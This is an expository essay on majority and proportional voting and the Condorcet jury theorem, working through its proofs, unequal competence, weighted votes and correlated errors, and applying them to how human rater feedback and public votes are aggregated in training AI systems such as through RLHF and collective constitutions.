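# Majority and proportional aggregation of preferences, and the assumptions of the Condorcet jury theorem

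## Two things a vote can be asked to do

A vote can be used to find a right answer or to represent people who want different things. Under majority rule, a group takes each question separately and adopts the option that more than half of the voters favour. The best-known argument that majorities decide well is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has a right answer and shows that, under certain conditions, a majority is more likely to find it than a single voter is. Proportional rules suit groups whose members want different things and hope to see their views represented. These rules give people who share a preference influence over outcomes in proportion to their number, so a third of the voters can expect to shape roughly a third of the decisions.

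Such votes often settle a policy, meaning a rule for how a group, a government or an AI system is to act in a class of cases. A voter is anyone or anything whose judgment or preference counts towards the result. This includes citizens at a polling station, the paid raters who compare a chatbot's answers, and the AI models that companies sometimes use in place of those raters.

Suppose that 100 people vote on whether an AI assistant's reply misleads users, and the vote splits 60 to 40. The assistant has been telling customers that a savings account has no fees, without mentioning a fee that starts in the second year. Whether the reply misleads is a question of fact, because customers either come away with a false belief or they do not. Each ballot is an attempt to answer that question, and if people are better than chance at spotting a misleading reply, the 60 are probably right. The 40 have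 no complaint about being outvoted, provided that they too wanted the correct answer. The split does not suggest that something went wrong, since 60 to 40 is the expected result if each person has a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) show in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that even in a panel of competent and independent advisers, visible dissent becomes nearly inevitable as the panel grows.

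In the chapter *Voting* of *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau argues that citizens vote on what the general will requires, and that those who lose the vote learn that they had misjudged it.

The 100 people could split the same way over whether the assistant should be blunt or gentle when it criticises a user's work, with 60 wanting it blunt and 40 wanting it gentle. Someone who finds blunt criticism discouraging has not made an error, and the size of the majority is no evidence of one. The 40 have a claim on the outcome because they will live with it as much as the 60 will. That claim is weaker than a veto, since one group has to lose and siding with the 60 disappoints fewer people. Still, the 40 get less of what they want, a loss they would not have had in the vote about fees.

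### Judgments, preferences and two standards for a vote

A judgment is an answer to a question whose correct answer does not depend on the vote, while a preference is a statement of what somebody wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), jury theorems apply only to judgments, because the decision must be capable of being correct or incorrect. Actions can meet this condition as well as beliefs. For example, a court's decision to convict is correct if the defendant committed the act. Philosophers dispute whether a desire or a value can be correct in the same way.

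Some factual questions are about other people's preferences, such as "Would users find this reply offensive?" If the 100 voters are a fair sample of users and each reports a personal reaction, the 60–40 split is itself the finding, and reducing it to "offensive" discards most of the information in the vote. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, concludes that AI developers should keep the percentages when votes measure a community's standards, though a simple yes or no may be a defensible summary of votes on an objective fact.

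The tally doesn't show which kind of question people were answering. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too wordy, but a careless rater can produce the same disagreement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports this difficulty in a collection of posts that three raters each had sorted by whether they were hateful or merely offensive. A 2–1 split might mean that one rater misread the post, or that the three draw the line in different places. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people also often answer without holding any settled view. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their analysis, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

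Political theorists judge votes by two standards that match the two versions of the ballot. The epistemic standard is whether a vote reaches the correct outcome, and the procedural standard is whether it treats people fairly. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, trace the difference to what makes an outcome right. A pure epistemic democrat holds that some fact about the best outcome exists independently of the procedure, and recommends whichever voting rule tracks that fact most reliably, while accepting that none does so perfectly. A pure procedural democrat denies that any such fact exists and holds that an outcome is right because a proper procedure produced it. Procedural democrats disagree about what makes a procedure proper. Some look only at how the rule turns votes into decisions, and want it to respond to all the preferences of all the people. Others add requirements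 about the surrounding institutions, such as a broad franchise, transparent rules and a hearing for those the decision affects.

List and Goodin observe that for a single question with two options, practically everyone recommends majority rule, whether they care about fair treatment or correct answers, so it is easy to defend a majority vote without noticing which defence one is giving. They say the two camps diverge when there are three or more options. The camps can also diverge with only two options if the same people vote repeatedly, because someone who cares about fair treatment may consider all the results together, while someone who cares about correct answers has no reason to look beyond each question.

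Many real votes are hard to classify as preferences or judgments. *Should the assistant be blunt?* could mean "which do you want?" or "which would be better for users in general?", and people who answer the second question are making a judgment, though one that is difficult to check. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* defends a similar reading of political votes, in which at least some ballots serve to identify the proposal that would best promote the public good. Critics reply that self-government means people's own wishes decide, and that a reliable method of finding the best policy is no substitute for it. The two standards can also support the same institution. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts we have reason to accept both because juries tend to reach the truth and because courts choose jurors at random.

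### How people's views reach an AI system

The most established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses comparisons of outputs. It starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text. The model produces two or more replies to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the one that better meets some criterion, such as being helpful or harmless. If several raters have compared the same replies, the developer may first combine their answers, for example by majority. The developer then fits a reward model, typically a second neural network, which takes a reply and returns a score r. Developers often use the Bradley–Terry formula for this, which gives the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). If the scores are equal, each reply has a probability of one half, and the wider the gap, the more likely the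 rater is to prefer the higher-scoring reply. Fitting adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Finally, reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring replies. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the method assumes raters' choices reflect one true reward function plus some noise. This assumption treats the choices as judgments, although developers habitually call them "preferences".

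People can also vote on written principles. Anthropic has a written account of how its model Claude should behave, which *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes as a crucial part of training. OpenAI keeps a comparable document, the Model Spec, which its *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. In Constitutional AI, an AI model uses such principles to compare replies, and its choices replace human ones in fitting the reward model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, let the public write the principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults, who contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers sorted the voters into two opinion groups and multiplied the rates of agreement in each, so a statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 50 per cent in the other would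 score 0.45. They then trained a model on the highest-scoring statements. This rule favours statements that both groups accept, so it is neither majority rule nor a proportional rule. OpenAI tried a less direct version, reported in *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked replies to prompts. Researchers and AI models used the rankings to draw up proposed changes to the Model Spec, and the company adopted some and rejected or postponed others. It concentrated on preferences that the participants shared and left their disagreements to later research.

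When a learned model votes for a person, the vote can be mistaken even on a matter of taste, because the model may report a preference that the person does not have. In virtual democracy, a developer trains a model on each person's past choices and then has the models vote on new cases, which is useful when a group faces more decisions than its members can attend to. Peters (2024), in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, lists trial systems for dilemmas facing self-driving cars, for kidney exchanges and for sharing out donated food. Language models allow a looser approach. Low, Duys and colleagues built a public website, Habermolt, and studied it in *Habermolt* (2026). On the site, an AI agent interviews its user, stores notes, and then writes opinions and ranks proposed group statements while the user is away. Opinions that the agents wrote from stored notes resembled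 one another more (an average similarity of 0.745) than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (0.649), and in one deliberation 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and resemblance is an indirect measure of how faithfully an agent represents its user. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses a more direct test, which checks an agent's predictions against what its user thinks of proposals that the user has not yet rated.

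With any of these routes, somebody has to decide what standing to give the votes. Coyne describes three possibilities for RLHF. Raters may supply evidence about a fact, much as in the vote on fees, or they may hold some authority over the system as representatives of the public, much as in the vote on bluntness. They may also be extensions of the designers, hired to answer as the designers would. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, saying they were aligning it to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". If raters have that job, a 60–40 split means only that some of them have misjudged how the designers would answer.

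Coyne would treat a question about medication doses as a matter of evidence, and would consult community standards on whether it is offensive to reproduce the offensive words in popular songs. Coyne would leave it to the public to decide whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The election had a winner, but everyone could agree on who won and still disagree about what the assistant should do. On tone, Coyne sides with the companies, arguing that a product's style belongs to its makers. This counts against the claim of the 40 who want gentle criticism. Their claim is strongest where a company, a public body or the users themselves have given the decision to the voters, and weak otherwise.

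### Ten matters, the same 60 and 40

The difference between majority rule and a proportional rule appears over a series of votes. It is hard to see in a single vote on tone, where one side gets its way and the other does not. Peters imagines raters who disagree about emojis on prompt after prompt, with 60 per cent strongly disliking them and 40 per cent enjoying them. A slightly larger version of this example is useful for comparing the rules.

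The 100 people share one assistant and have the right to choose its defaults on ten recurring matters: whether it criticises bluntly or gently, gives short or long answers, uses emojis, makes jokes, addresses people by first name, swears when the user swears, writes in lists or paragraphs, asks questions before starting a task, offers unrequested suggestions, and ends by proposing a next step. Each matter has exactly two options, and any combination of choices is possible. The same 60 people take one side on all ten, and the other 40 take the opposite side. Everyone cares equally about all ten matters.

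The example assumes that nobody can switch to a personal setting, but in practice many users can. Conitzer and colleagues consider going further by building separate systems for groups that disagree, much as a party of diners might split between two restaurants. They also note that this doesn't work in every case, since a national government may want one system that affects all its citizens. OpenAI invests in personalisation but still describes a model's defaults as powerful.

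How many of the ten defaults should follow the wishes of the 40? If the ten questions were factual, such as whether each of ten stock replies misleads customers, the tallies would look the same, but it would be strange to give the 40 a share of the answers for the sake of fairness.

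## The Condorcet jury theorem

If each of the 100 voters has a 60 per cent chance of spotting a misleading reply, the majority's chance is a good deal better than 60 per cent. Condorcet's theorem makes it possible to work out how much better. He published it in a long essay on the probability of majority decisions, and later authors have restated it in modern notation. Their version has six premises:

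1. The group chooses between two options.
2. One option is the common correct answer, meaning that it is right for everyone, whatever the vote turns out to be.
3. Every voter has the same probability p of choosing it, and p is above 1/2. This probability is the voter's competence.
4. Votes are independent: learning that one voter is right or wrong tells you nothing about whether another is.
5. Voters are sincere, and vote for the option they believe to be correct.
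6. The group follows majority rule. (An odd number of voters rules out ties.)

It follows that the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and that this probability approaches 1 as the group grows without limit.

Sincere voting has to be a separate assumption because people who all want the right verdict can sometimes have reason to vote against their own judgment. The p in the theorem is general competence, a voter's probability of being right averaged over all questions of a given kind. A voter with a p of 0.6 could therefore find most of the questions easy and get most of the others wrong.

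### Why larger groups do better

Write n = 2m + 1 for the number of voters and q = 1 − p for the probability that a voter is wrong. Since the votes are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the chance that h particular voters are right while the rest are wrong is p^h q^(n−h). There are C(n, h) ways to pick which h voters are right. A correct majority needs at least m + 1 of them, so its probability is

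P(n) = Σ C(n, h) p^h q^(n−h), summed from h = m + 1 to h = n.

If three voters are each right with probability p = 0.6, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

To see why the probability rises, suppose two more people join a group of 2m + 1. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. They rescue the group if m of the original voters were right, m + 1 were wrong, and both newcomers are right. The probability of this is C(2m+1, m) p^m q^(m+1) × p². They spoil a correct decision if m + 1 of the original voters were right, m were wrong, and both newcomers are wrong, which has probability C(2m+1, m) p^(m+1) q^m × q². The net gain is the difference:

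P(2m+3) − P(2m+1) = C(2m+1, m) (pq)^(m+1) (p − q).

The gain is positive whenever p is greater than q, that is, above 1/2. For p = 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 0.048, from three to five adds 0.035, and from five to seven adds 0.028.

The probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows, even though the gains shrink. This follows from the law of large numbers, by which the proportion of correct votes converges to p. The majority can be wrong only if that proportion falls below 1/2, which for p = 0.6 means falling 0.1 below the expected value. The standard deviation of the proportion is √(pq/n), which is about 0.049 for 100 voters and 0.0049 for 10,000, so a shortfall of 0.1 goes from unlikely to practically impossible. Chebyshev's inequality proves the result by showing that the probability of a wrong majority is at most pq / (n(p − 1/2)²), which falls towards zero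 as n grows.

The table gives the probability that a majority is right at three levels of competence. List and Goodin calculated most of the figures for 0.6 and 0.51, and the others follow from the formula.

| Voters | p = 0.6 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.515 | 0.352 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.527 | 0.247 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.580 | 0.021 |
| 1,001 | over 0.999 | 0.737 | under 0.001 |

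If 101 people with a competence of 0.6 judge the reply about fees, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. At a competence of 0.51, roughly 10,500 voters would be needed to do as well. Chance variation in the proportion of correct votes shrinks only with the square root of the number of voters, so voters with a tenth of the edge over a coin toss have to be about a hundred times as numerous. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) points out that with a competence of 0.8, just 13 voters reach a correct majority more than 99 per cent of the time.

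In the last column, p is below 1/2, so p − q is negative and every added pair of voters makes the majority less reliable. A single voter therefore does better than any larger group. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* calls jury theorems "two-edged" for this reason. The tally alone cannot show which column applies, because a 60–40 split is expected both from voters with a competence of 0.6 whose majority is right and from voters with a competence of 0.4 whose majority is wrong.

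The theorem gives the probability, before anyone votes, that the majority will be right. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* also discusses how far the result should persuade those who lost. If the two options were equally likely to be correct beforehand, Bayes' theorem puts the odds that the majority is right at (p/q)^d, where d is its lead in votes. In the 60–40 vote, d is 20, so the odds are about 3,300 to 1 if p = 0.6 but only about 2.2 to 1 if p = 0.51.

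Under the formula, a vote of 510 to 490 is exactly as convincing as one of 60 to 40, because both have a lead of 20. This odd result depends on treating p as known. A thousand independent voters with a competence of 0.6 should produce about 600 correct votes, and 510 is nearly six standard deviations below that. An observer who saw such a result should conclude that the voters were less competent than assumed, or that their votes were not independent.

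### Voters of unequal competence

*Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) assumes that voters judge independently but lets their competence vary. It proves that as the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 if average competence stays above 1/2 by some fixed amount, and approaches 0 if it stays below 1/2 by some fixed amount. A large electorate can therefore include many people who do worse than chance and still be very likely to decide correctly, as long as average competence is high enough. Philip Boland published a related result in the same year.

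Owen and colleagues showed that when average competence is exactly 1/2, the probability that the majority of a large group is right can be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.61, depending on how competence is spread. The high figure comes from an unusual case in which just under half of the n voters are always wrong and the remaining (n + 1)/2 are each right with probability n/(n + 1). The majority is then right only if all the better voters are right, which has probability (n/(n + 1))^((n+1)/2). This equals 0.5625 for three voters and approaches e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, as n grows.

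In small groups, the average competence can be below 1/2 even though the majority is right more than half the time, and the reverse can also happen. Three voters with competences of 0.72, 0.72 and 0 average 0.48, yet their majority is right 52 per cent of the time, because it is right whenever the first two voters are both right. Competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 average 0.52, but the majority is right only 48 per cent of the time.

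*When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?* (Berend and Paroush, 1998) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the theorem to hold when voters are independent but unequally competent. The theorem can fail if average competence approaches 1/2 as the group grows, because the expected lead of the correct votes must grow faster than the chance variation in their number. If the average is 1/2 + 1/√n, for example, the majority's reliability levels off near 0.98.

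Under these results, the probability of a correct majority decision still approaches 1 as the group grows, but it may not rise steadily. If two people with a competence of 0.6 join an expert with a competence of 0.9, and the three decide by majority, the probability of a correct decision falls from 0.9 to 0.79. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two defences of larger groups. The first assumes that a larger group is a new random draw from the population rather than the old group plus weaker members. Each member's expected competence is then the population average, and the original theorem applies with that average as p. The second defence is that nobody knows reliably who the experts are. A degree, for instance, may be a poor guide to judgment on the question, and excluding people without one could make the group worse.

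### Weighted votes and unequal costs

When someone knows the voters' competences, counting all votes equally wastes information. The best rule for independent voters gives a voter of competence p a weight of log(p/(1 − p)) and adopts the option with the greater total weight. Grofman and colleagues credit this result to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush and to Lloyd Shapley, and note that it had appeared earlier in work on pattern recognition and on building reliable machines from unreliable parts.

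The weights come from Bayes' theorem. A vote for an option by someone with competence p multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each voter adds a fixed weight to the option they choose, regardless of who else is in the group. With natural logarithms, a competence of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.20, 0.6 gives 0.41, and 0.5 gives 0. A voter with competence below 0.5 gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other option.

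Grofman and colleagues illustrate the gain from weighting votes with five voters, two with a competence of 0.9 and three with a competence of 0.6. Either of the two experts alone is right 90 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a simple majority of all five, which is right 88 per cent of the time. With the best weights, the group is right 93 per cent of the time. Under these weights, the two experts decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when the experts disagree.

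Simple majority often remains the best rule when competence differs modestly between voters. In a group of three with competences of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.70, no single weight exceeds the other two combined, so the weighted rule gives the same results as simple majority. If the first voter's competence drops to 0.55, the third voter's weight exceeds the other two combined, and the best rule is to let the third voter decide alone. Grofman and colleagues also reported unpublished work suggesting that weights improve little on simple majority in large groups.

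Weighting votes by competence requires an estimate of each voter's competence, even when the correct answers are unknown. Scott Feld showed that counting how often each voter agrees with the majority can approximate it. If errors are independent and the group is reasonably competent, the majority is usually right, so frequent agreement suggests competence. But if many voters make the same mistakes, the method counts those mistakes as evidence of competence.

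Simple majority is the best rule when voters are equally competent, both options are equally likely to be correct at the outset, and the two possible errors are equally costly. If the costs or the starting odds differ, the threshold moves. For equally competent voters, the group should adopt option A over option B when

Suppose that exactly one of two options, A and B, is correct, and that each voter independently votes for the correct one with probability p and the wrong one with probability q = 1 − p. Adopting A then has a lower expected cost than adopting B when (votes for A − votes for B) × log(p/q) > log(cost of wrongly adopting A / cost of wrongly adopting B) − log(prior odds that A is correct).

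If the two kinds of error are equally bad and the prior odds are even, the right-hand side is zero and any lead is enough. Suppose that a court considers a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, that guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial, and that jurors have a competence of 0.6. Conviction then requires a lead of more than log 10 / log 1.5, or about 5.7 votes. In a jury of 12 that means 9 to 3, but in a jury of 100 it means only 53 to 47, because the rule requires a fixed lead rather than a fixed share of the votes. The calculation therefore does not support a standing two-thirds requirement. It also depends heavily on independence, because the votes of 100 jurors who all believed the same lying witness are not 100 separate pieces of evidence.

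How often voters make each kind of error is separate from how much harm it does. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem*, Condorcet implicitly assumed that a juror is as likely to convict an innocent person as to free a guilty one. If jurors lean towards conviction, the group can compensate by requiring a larger lead for a guilty verdict. This reduces wrongful convictions but increases wrongful acquittals. By contrast, Grofman and colleagues report a result by Alan Gelfand and Herbert Solomon that a 12-member jury deciding by simple majority makes fewer errors of both kinds than a 6-member one, provided that its members are better than chance.

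### More than two options

Many decisions offer more than two options, and a voter choosing among five may well be right less than half the time. List and Goodin proved that the theorem still holds for plurality voting, in which each voter names one option and the one with the most votes wins. Voters must still be independent and equally competent, but they need only be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. The right option is then more likely to win than any other, and, again by the law of large numbers, its probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If voters choose the right option with probability 0.40 and each of two wrong ones with probability 0.30, a large vote will split roughly 40–30–30, and the right option will win even though most people voted for a wrong one.

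The right option can be more likely to win than any other and still lose most of the time. In one of List and Goodin's examples, each voter chooses the right option with probability 0.40 and the two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. The right option wins outright only 41 per cent of the time with 11 voters, 61 per cent with 51 voters, and 97 per cent with 1,001 voters. The condition fails if one wrong answer is so tempting that voters are more likely to choose it than the right one. If the probabilities were 0.40 for the right option and 0.45 for a popular misconception, adding voters would make the misconception more likely to win.

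Condorcet preferred to compare the options two at a time and choose the one that beats each of the others, though such an option does not always exist. He believed that this option was the most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that the Borda count, which gives options points according to their place in each voter's ranking, is sometimes a better guide. List and Goodin explain that the winner of the pairwise contests is the best estimate when voters are nearly always right about each pair, and the Borda winner is the best estimate when they are barely better than chance.

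List and Goodin also estimated how much a group's accuracy depends on its voting rule. To model how voters rank the options below their first choice, they treated each ranking as a series of random draws in which likelier options tend to come out earlier. With 51 voters, each with a probability of 0.40 of ranking the right option first and 0.30 for each of the two wrong ones, plurality picked the right option 67 per cent of the time, pairwise comparison 74 per cent and the Borda count 76 per cent. The Coombs system, which repeatedly eliminates the option that most voters rank last, came within a percentage point of the Borda count. List and Goodin regard such differences as small enough that a large group may choose its rule for procedural reasons. This is convincing for a city, but in this example a panel of 51 would be right about nine percentage points less often with plurality than with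 the Borda count.

### Neglect, rediscovery and the dispute over elections

The mathematician Laplace took up Condorcet's ideas, and in 1837 Poisson studied how accurate criminal juries are when they decide by majority. Grofman and colleagues write that work on the subject then appeared dead for more than a hundred years. The economist Duncan Black rediscovered the theorem and discussed it in *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958). The name "Condorcet jury theorem" seems to date from a 1975 article by Bernard Grofman.

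Black did not think the theorem applied to elections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he dismissed the idea that elections have an independent standard of correctness. If he was right, an election has no correct option, so p, the probability of choosing the correct option, has no meaning there. The proof would still hold, but political theorists would lose the application that interests them most.

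Brian Barry was perhaps the first twentieth-century political theorist to argue, in 1965, that the theorem mattered for democracy. In 1986, Joshua Cohen gave the position a more definite form, which he called an epistemic conception of democracy. According to List and Goodin, Cohen added to the epistemic standard the claims that votes express beliefs about what meets it and that citizens adjust their beliefs partly in light of what others believe. In 1988, Grofman and Feld linked the theorem to Rousseau's general will, and Estlund, Waldron and colleagues returned to the comparison in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (1989).

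Epistemic democrats have several replies to Black. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* surveys accounts of the public good from Aristotle, Locke, Rousseau, Mill and Rawls, without trying to show that any one of them is correct. Under each account, some policies would be better than others for society as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a correct answer need not be a moral fact independent of human opinion. It can depend on a standard that a society has constructed for itself, as long as the standard was in place before the vote. On this view, the more common problem is that the question is ambiguous, like the one about bluntness. Voters in a presidential election may be judging either who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences.

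Black's objection is therefore too broad if he meant it to cover every public vote. If voters in a referendum on a road scheme agree that the only aim is to reduce deaths, one option is better than the other, even if nobody can confidently say which. The objection is much stronger where voters disagree about the aim, and in a general election they usually disagree about both the aims and how to achieve them.

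One can accept that some political questions have correct answers without relying on the theorem. David Estlund defends an epistemic view of democracy but rejects the assumption that voters are better than chance, and calls the theorem "too shaky a basis" for the argument. In 1971, John Rawls questioned whether citizens who discuss public questions with one another before voting can be independent enough for the theorem to apply.

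## Independence: when voters share their errors

Rawls's doubt concerned citizens who discuss a question before they vote. Voters who never meet can also make the same mistakes as each other, and a secret ballot does not prevent this.

### Secret ballots and common causes

Two votes are causally independent if neither influences the other. A secret ballot ensures this because nobody can see another person's vote in time to copy it. The jury theorem, however, requires probabilistic independence, which means that whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring probabilistic independence from causal independence. Votes that don't influence one another can still be wrong together if something else influences them all.

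Suppose the 100 people judging the reply about the savings account all check it against the bank's one-page summary, which leaves out the second-year fee. They sit in separate rooms and vote in secret, and most of them wrongly approve the reply. If you learned that one of them was wrong, you would have reason to suspect the summary and expect errors from the others. Learning that one of them was right would be some evidence that the summary was adequate. This is why common causes usually make voters' errors positively correlated.

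Voters' judgments can have common causes other than shared evidence. Voters who share a language, a method or a set of concepts tend to frame a question alike, and people in the same hot, noisy room may all judge badly. Discussion adds more common causes, because voters hear each other's evidence and arguments, but it can also improve their judgment.

### How many voters a correlated group is worth

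Let X equal 1 for a voter who is right and 0 for one who is wrong. If every voter has competence p, each X has variance p(1 − p). Write ρ for the error correlation, and assume that it is the same for every pair of voters, so that each pair has covariance ρp(1 − p). The variance of the total number of correct votes is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

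Var = p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With independent voters, ρ is zero and the variance is p(1 − p)/n. The effective number of voters is the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much as that of the actual group. Setting the two variances equal gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 101 voters whose errors have a correlation ρ of 0.1, the effective number of independent voters is 101/11, or about 9. Adding more voters barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 10. A correlation of 0.1 is hard to notice between two people. If each voter has a 0.60 chance of being right, learning that one is right raises the chance that another is right only to 0.64, and learning that the first is wrong lowers it to 0.54.

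How often the majority is right also depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose a shared influence, such as the quality of the evidence, gives every voter the same probability θ of being right on a given question. Given θ, the voters err independently. Across questions, θ averages p, and the covariance between two voters being right equals the variance of θ, so ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)).

A convenient choice for θ is the beta distribution, which takes values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the resulting error correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). A competence of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.1 therefore require a = 5.4 and b = 3.6. The probability that exactly h of n voters are right is C(n, h) B(a + h, b + n − h) / B(a, b), where B is the beta function. Summing over every h greater than n/2 gives the majority's accuracy.

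| Voters | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 | Majority accuracy at ρ = 0 | Majority accuracy at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.648 | 0.635 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 0.753 | 0.685 |
| 101 | 9.2 | 0.979 | 0.728 |
| 1,001 | 9.9 | over 0.999 | 0.735 |
| Limit | 10 | 1 | 0.736 |

The accuracy levels off because the share of correct votes on a question converges to θ rather than to p. The majority in a very large group is right when θ is above 1/2 and wrong when it is below. Under this beta distribution, θ is above 1/2 with probability 0.736. Adding voters does not correct the majority on the remaining questions, where the shared influence misleads most people.

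Correlation also weakens the evidence in a tally. With independent voters of competence 0.6, a 60–40 vote puts the odds that the majority is right at about 3,300 to 1. With the beta-distributed influence, the odds are only about 2 to 1. Even if a million votes split 60–40, the odds would be only about 2.1 to 1, because the tally would show that θ was close to either 0.6 or 0.4, and 0.6 is only about twice as likely. People tend to overlook this effect of correlation. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

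The figure of 0.736 depends on the beta distribution, since p and ρ alone do not determine how often a majority is right. If θ is instead 0.8 on three-eighths of questions and 0.48 on the rest, competence still averages 0.6 and the correlation is still 0.1, but the majority in a very large group is right only 37.5 per cent of the time. If θ is 0.9 on about 21 per cent of questions and 0.52 on the rest, p and ρ are again the same, but the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows.

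Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, explains that voters' competences and pairwise correlations do not fully determine how often the majority is right. Ten voters can be right and wrong in 1,024 patterns, but their competences and pairwise correlations supply only 56 equations for the probabilities of those patterns, so many distributions fit. Kaniovski describes a family of these distributions in which correlation has no effect on the majority's accuracy. The effective number of voters, which gives the variance of the vote share exactly, is therefore only a rough guide to accuracy. It happens to work well in the beta example, since nine independent voters would be right 73 per cent of the time.

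In small groups, correlation can make a majority less reliable than one of its members. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, note that this can happen when competence is low and correlation high. For example, if three voters each have a competence of 0.6, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair and no further dependence among all three, then all three are right 43.2 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 14.4 per cent. The majority is therefore right 57.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a single voter. A lone dissenter is right on another 21.6 per cent of questions, so when this group splits, the minority is right more often than the majority. In the same model, Kaniovski found that enlarging a positively correlated jury can reduce its accuracy up to a certain size and increase it beyond that.

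### Opinion leaders and tolerable correlation

In 1989 Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong modelled a group with an opinion leader, whose judgment each of the others copies with some probability. Suppose everyone has a competence of 0.6, and each follower copies the leader with probability c and otherwise judges independently. When the leader is wrong, a follower can be right only by judging independently, so the probability of being right is 0.6(1 − c), which falls below 1/2 once c exceeds 1/6. Beyond that point, the majority in a very large group is almost never right unless the leader is, so it is right about 60 per cent of the time, even if followers usually judge independently.

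The correlation between two followers in this model is c², because their votes are linked only when both copy the leader. A correlation of 0.1 therefore means each follower copies the leader about 32 per cent of the time. The limiting accuracy is then 0.6, compared with 0.736 for the beta-distributed influence at the same p and ρ.

In 1993, Sven Berg modelled people voting in sequence, with each vote depending on all the earlier ones. Early mistakes can then lock the group into the wrong answer.

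According to Kaniovski, the economist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that both of Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average correlation between voters stays below a certain bound, which becomes stricter as the group grows. Ladha obtained stronger results in 1993 for voters who are statistically interchangeable, and extended them to several particular distributions in 1995.

If the average correlation between voters shrinks to zero as the group grows, the variance formula implies that the variance of the vote share does too, and by Chebyshev's inequality the majority's accuracy approaches 1. For example, suppose voters live in households of four, with an error correlation of 0.5 within each household and none between households. The factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is now the average correlation, is 2.5 for any number of households. The vote share of a thousand voters then has the same variance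 as that of 400 independent voters, and a million voters are equivalent to 400,000. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato 2017) proves a more general result, that a suitably chosen voting rule converges on the correct answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows.

These results are reassuring if voters share errors mainly with family, friends or neighbours, but not if everyone relies on the same newspaper, search engine or AI model, because the average correlation then stays roughly constant however many people vote.

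### Conditional independence

In Ladha's 1993 model, votes are correlated overall but independent once the voters' information is taken as given. This is called conditional independence, which means that votes are independent once the influences voters share are held fixed. In the savings-account example, someone who already knows that the bank's summary omits the fee learns nothing more about the other voters from one voter's mistake.

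The idea rests on a principle, associated with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, that events which do not influence one another are independent given their common causes. The principle applies to secret ballots but not to people who copy one another's votes, since one vote can then directly influence the next.

Theorists who assume independence have to choose which facts to hold fixed. Most hold fixed only the fact that makes an answer correct, such as whether the defendant is guilty. They assume that jurors err independently in cases where the defendant is guilty, and also in cases where the defendant is innocent. Holding guilt or innocence fixed removes little of the correlation if all the jurors heard the same lying witness. Holding the testimony fixed as well makes independence more plausible, but makes it harder to assume that jurors are competent in every case.

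### Panels of AI judges

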